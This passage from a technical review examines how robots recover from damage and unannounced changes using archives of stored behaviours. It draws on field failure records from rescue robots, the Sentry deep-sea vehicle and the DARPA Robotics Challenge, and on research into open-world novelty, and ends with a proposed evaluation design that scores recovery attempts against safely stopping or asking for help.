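Stalls are the exception in the second column because they result from the agent's own choices. In the other six rows, the designers knew what would change even if the agent did not. For example, Gallotta and colleagues' program had to detect changes in the wind without a signal, but its designers knew that the wind would vary. Such knowledge can influence a design unintentionally. The hexapod's descriptor measured how much each leg touched the ground, and most of the tests then damaged legs.

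The last two columns are almost as uniform. The agent nearly always has a usable score, and only the walking robots that learn without resets have to continue from wherever the last trial ended.

### What fails in the field

*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combines ten studies of ground robots used in search and rescue or by the military, including one on the rescue work at the World Trade Center. The robots ran for an average of only 6 to 20 hours between failures, or about one to four failures in 24 hours of work.

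The main cause of failure differed between studies. In one, half the failures were in the effectors, the parts a robot uses to move or handle things. In another, 54% were in the control system. Tests that remove a leg or lock a joint imitate effector failures. Control system failures are harder to recover from with an archive, because the search through the archive usually runs on that system. Short wireless range and too little bandwidth for video were also common problems, and a new gait would not fix them.

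Carlson's thesis, *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (2004), reports that in one set of records, 94% of failures stopped the robot from continuing its task until someone repaired it. Robots that could carry on in even some of those cases would be much more useful.

These records are more than twenty years old. More recent ones come from Sentry, an autonomous deep-sea robot. Thierauf and Scheutz, in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, analysed reports on 445 of its dives up to 2024, about 5,400 hours of operation. They counted any departure from the plan as a failure event. At least one occurred on 192 dives (43%). Sentry still completed its mission on 168 of those, and the mission was aborted on the other 24 (5% of all dives).

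Hardware, software, the environment and people all caused failures, and no category accounted for a majority. Most faults were intermittent. These classifications are less certain than the number of aborted dives, because two language models made them from written reports. The models agreed on 68% of cases, and Thierauf and Scheutz settled the rest by hand.

On one dive, a methane sensor attached to the outside of Sentry caused uneven drag, and the robot had trouble keeping to its course above 0.6 metres per second. The crew kept later surveys below that speed. An archive with slow and fast ways of swimming could have provided the same solution, but a speed limit could have too. Sentry's record shows that existing software and human operators already deal with most problems, and an archive has to improve on that.

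The most detailed account of failures comes from the 2015 finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency. According to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*, 23 teams had an hour to complete eight tasks. The robots carried their own power, and the organisers degraded communications for much of the time. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' own reports of what went wrong. The account may be incomplete, because the reports were voluntary and the researchers had also competed.

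| What went wrong | Closest test of an archive | Could a stored alternative help? |
|---|---|---|
| A forearm stopped working | Stuck joints | Yes, if it used the other arm |
| A drill bit was slightly longer than the one used in practice | Pushing objects of unfamiliar shape | Possibly |
| The robot misjudged the height of the ground by 4 centimetres and fell | None | Possibly, if it tolerated uneven steps |
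| A software bug caused a fall | None | Only if it avoided the faulty code |
| The operators lost contact with the robot for at least six minutes | None | Yes, if the robot could start it alone |
| Operators made mistakes under time pressure | None | Probably not |

Operator errors were especially common. Each of the top six teams made at least one that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task.

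Many of the other changes were much smaller than the loss of a leg. Atkeson and colleagues also recall an earlier DARPA project in which behaviours that worked perfectly in their laboratories failed or became erratic on a supposedly identical course elsewhere. Laboratory tests of archives therefore tend to use changes that are larger but simpler than many of those that stop robots in practice.

The contest is also a good argument for storing alternatives. Atkeson and colleagues used an Atlas humanoid robot, and some part of it failed every few hours or, at best, every few days. Its two electric forearms rarely worked at the same time. The team had prepared to use the drill with two hands because this was more reliable when both arms worked, and later called that a big mistake.

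Most teams' robots had only one plan for each task. Of the robots that attempted every task, Atkeson and colleagues thought only two would have been useful in a real disaster. One was CHIMP, which had a much richer library of plans. The other was their own Atlas, so the comparison does not show that the library made the difference.

### How open-world change is harder

Several things can change at once. Cully and colleagues removed two legs in one test, and Kaushik and colleagues combined leg damage with different friction, but most experiments change one thing at a time. A designer who lists 20 possible faults has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to consider. An archive search handles combinations better than a list of prepared responses does, because it measures only the combined effect. But combined faults leave fewer usable behaviours. If two unrelated faults each leave 20% of an archive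 usable, only 4% is usable when both occur. One fault can also cause others. Thierauf and Scheutz describe how poor power regulation can make several sensors and motors fail in turn.

The hexapod's leg was missing throughout the search, whereas most of Sentry's faults were intermittent. Suppose a loose wire cuts the power to one leg for half of every minute. A gait that relies on this leg reaches 0.30 metres per second with power and 0.04 without, for an average of 0.17. Another gait, which barely uses the leg, always reaches 0.21. The second gait is better, but an eight-second trial of the first can easily take place while the power is on, and the robot will then stop searching. Repeated trials would expose the problem but take more time. Trials can also make a fault worse. The motors in the Atlas's forearms shut down when they overheated, so each strenuous attempt could have left less capacity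 for the next.

Goals can also change during a mission, as when bad weather or a shortage of ship time forces Sentry's operators to alter a dive. The grid tasks do change the goal, but the agent receives a signal that a new task has begun and a reward when it succeeds. If a walking robot's operators began to care more about battery life than speed, its recorded speeds would no longer show which gait to use.

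A robot may also lose the ability to tell whether a trial succeeded. On several dives, Sentry's navigation sensors stopped giving sensible readings, and the operators could not correct its position from the surface. A walking robot with the same problem could not measure its speed, so it would have no basis for choosing a gait. None of the hexapod tests combined a damaged leg with a damaged camera.

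Some trials cannot be undone. Atkeson and colleagues report that no two-legged robot that fell in the DARPA Robotics Challenge finals got up again. IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge* describes one that fell while getting out of a car and then leaked hydraulic fluid. If each trial carries a 5% risk of ending the mission, a robot has an 86% chance of surviving three trials, 66% of surviving eight, and 36% of surviving twenty. Constraints that rule out unsafe trials can lower the risk, but only if the robot's predictions of danger are still accurate after the damage.

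Sometimes no stored behaviour works. The hexapod's search keeps the fastest gait it has tried, however slow, and never stops the robot instead. Xu and colleagues' household agent also has no way to give up, so it cycles through its templates until it makes progress or runs out of steps.

Atkeson's team took the opposite approach in *No Falls, No Resets*. When their robot detected signs of a catastrophic failure, it stopped and let a remote operator take over. In a rehearsal, the padded cage around its head caught on a door frame. The controller detected an unexpected sideways force and kept both feet on the ground. Stopping prevented several falls during practice and at the contest. It required no stored alternative, but it did require a working link to a person and a posture in which it was safe to stop.

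### Research on open-world novelty

Langley's paper sets out a research programme for agents that face sudden, unannounced changes. The agent starts with enough expertise to do its job under the original conditions. It must then work out when the change happened and how to revise what it knows, using limited experience of the new conditions. Langley divides this work among four components: one performs the task, another monitors for anything unexpected, a third diagnoses the cause, and a fourth repairs the faulty knowledge.

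The hexapod's method does not diagnose faults. This helps when a fault is unfamiliar, because the method doesn't depend on a list of known faults. However, a diagnosis could be useful in other tasks. A robot that has identified that its left arm has failed can rule out every two-handed plan at once, while one that has detected only that its last plan failed may have to try several.

Langley classifies changes by what they affect:

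- **Space and conditions across it**, such as the size of the area, the currents or the grip of the road.
- **Structures**, such as new kinds of object or creature.
- **Processes**, such as what happens when the agent turns or lifts something.
- **Constraints**, such as physical laws, goals and social rules.

Most archive tests change either the robot's surroundings, such as friction or wind, or the effects of its actions, as when a leg breaks. Few introduce new kinds of object or new social rules. Langley's definition also has a gap, because it assumes that changes are fairly stable and that the agent can update its knowledge faster than the environment changes. An agent that passed a test based on this definition might still fail when conditions kept drifting.

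Langley drew on DARPA's Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) programme. In ASDNews' *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), the programme's manager, Ted Senator, described four steps for an AI system: recognise that the world has changed, characterise the change, adapt the response, and update the model of the world. The programme called for software that would generate new situations at different levels of a novelty hierarchy. The nine types of novelty concerned object classes, object attributes, representations, relations, interactions, capabilities, the environment, goals and context.

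On this list, a missing leg is a change in capabilities. Based on the programme's tentative ranking, Langley suggests that agents will recover more easily from new objects and attributes than from changed interactions and capabilities. If so, the damaged robots have faced one of the harder types of change. But this is a hypothesis, and success with a hard type does not guarantee success with an easier one that the agent has never faced.

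Langley also proposes measuring detection separately from recovery. Suppose one agent notices a fault after 2 seconds and needs another 60 to recover, while a second notices after 50 and recovers in 12. Both take 62 seconds, but the first needs a better search and the second a better detector. In many archive experiments, researchers start timing at the moment of damage or tell the agent about the change, so they measure only the search.

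*NovGrid* (2022) offers a way to test whether agents detect changes in grid worlds. It extends MiniGrid, the set of tasks that Lillo and Cheney used for TeLAPA, by changing how objects such as doors, keys and lava behave at a chosen point during training. Researchers can also add their own changes. Making such changes unannounced would test detection, which TeLAPA's original experiments left out.

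Whether something counts as new also depends on the agent. Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, reject the view, which they find in work by Boult and others, that novelty is a property of objects. They define a feature ν of the world as novel for an agent with knowledge K if

K ⊬ ν

which means that the agent cannot derive ν from what it already knows. They then classify novelties by their effect on the agent's task. In their main example, an agent gathers materials in a game like Minecraft to build a pogo stick, and an unfamiliar character called the supplier appears.

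| Type | Definition | Example | What an archive can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibitive | Every plan the agent can make fails, but a plan that uses the novelty would work | Only the supplier now has a necessary ingredient | Little, unless a stored behaviour happens to use the novelty |
| Obstructive | A known action stops working | A knee locks and a gait fails | Supply another action, if one still works |
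| Beneficial | Using the novelty gives a shorter plan | The supplier offers a shortcut | Little, because performance has not dropped and no search begins |
| Nuisance | Using the novelty gives no better plan | The supplier has no effect on the task | Nothing is needed |

Nearly all the archive experiments test recovery from obstructive novelties, for which a stored alternative behaviour is a natural remedy. A prohibitive novelty requires the agent to learn something about the world that its old behaviours do not reflect.

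Goel and colleagues had a separate evaluation team test their agents in a simulated game with "concealed novelties" that the developers had not seen. They report that the agents still completed their tasks efficiently. Their system combines planning, reinforcement learning and computer vision, so the result provides little evidence about archives, but it does show that tests with hidden changes are feasible. Physical robots did much worse at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, where the organisers controlled the course. Atkeson and colleagues write that most robots, including older, well-tested designs, performed poorly and often fell, even though the teams knew a great deal about most of the tasks in advance.

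### A test that would come closer

The following design for a walking robot combines these ideas:

1. The developers build the archive, fix every setting and hand over the robot. Only then does an outside team choose the changes, using field records as a guide. It uses each change for one round, since developers would prepare for any that they had seen.
2. Changes begin at random times without a signal. Some runs combine a weak motor with a slippery floor, some have a fault that comes and goes, and some have conditions that worsen throughout the search. A few runs have no change, to reveal false alarms.
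3. The robot chooses behaviours using its own sensors, which may be faulty, while the outside team measures its real performance separately. The goal sometimes changes halfway through.
4. Nobody puts the robot back at the start. Every trial costs points, and a fall that the robot cannot recover from ends the run.
5. In some runs, no stored behaviour is good enough. The organisers can confirm this in simulation by running the whole archive under the new conditions, which takes only minutes for one the size of the hexapod's. The right response is to stop safely or ask for help.

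The scoring has to make asking for help worthwhile without making it the best answer to everything. Suppose that finishing the mission earns 100 points, asking for help earns 30, wrecking the robot loses 100, and each trial costs 2. After several failures, the robot estimates that one more trial has a 20% chance of finding a gait that will complete the mission and a 10% chance of wrecking it. If neither happens, it will ask for help. The expected score for trying is

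0.2 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 + 0.7 × 30 − 2 = 29

so the robot should ask for help now and take the 30 points. If the risk of wrecking the robot were 5%, the expected score would rise to 35.5, and it should try again. An agent that always asked for help immediately would score 30 every time, far less than one that recovered when it could.

The hexapod's search already produces some of the information needed for this decision. The robot could use a gait's predicted speed and uncertainty to estimate the chance that the gait reaches a required minimum speed. These estimates might be far too optimistic under an unfamiliar fault, and a robot that relied on them too heavily would score worse on the test.

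This test would be easiest to run in simulation. Langley favours simulators because real environments offer few opportunities to introduce new conditions in a controlled way, and recommends averaging over tens of runs. But Atkeson and colleagues doubt that more testing in simulation would have made much difference to the contest robots. Several teams' bugs had survived extensive tests in simulation and on replicas of the course. Simulated tests could cover many combinations of changes, but some runs on a real robot should follow, at a site the developers have never used.
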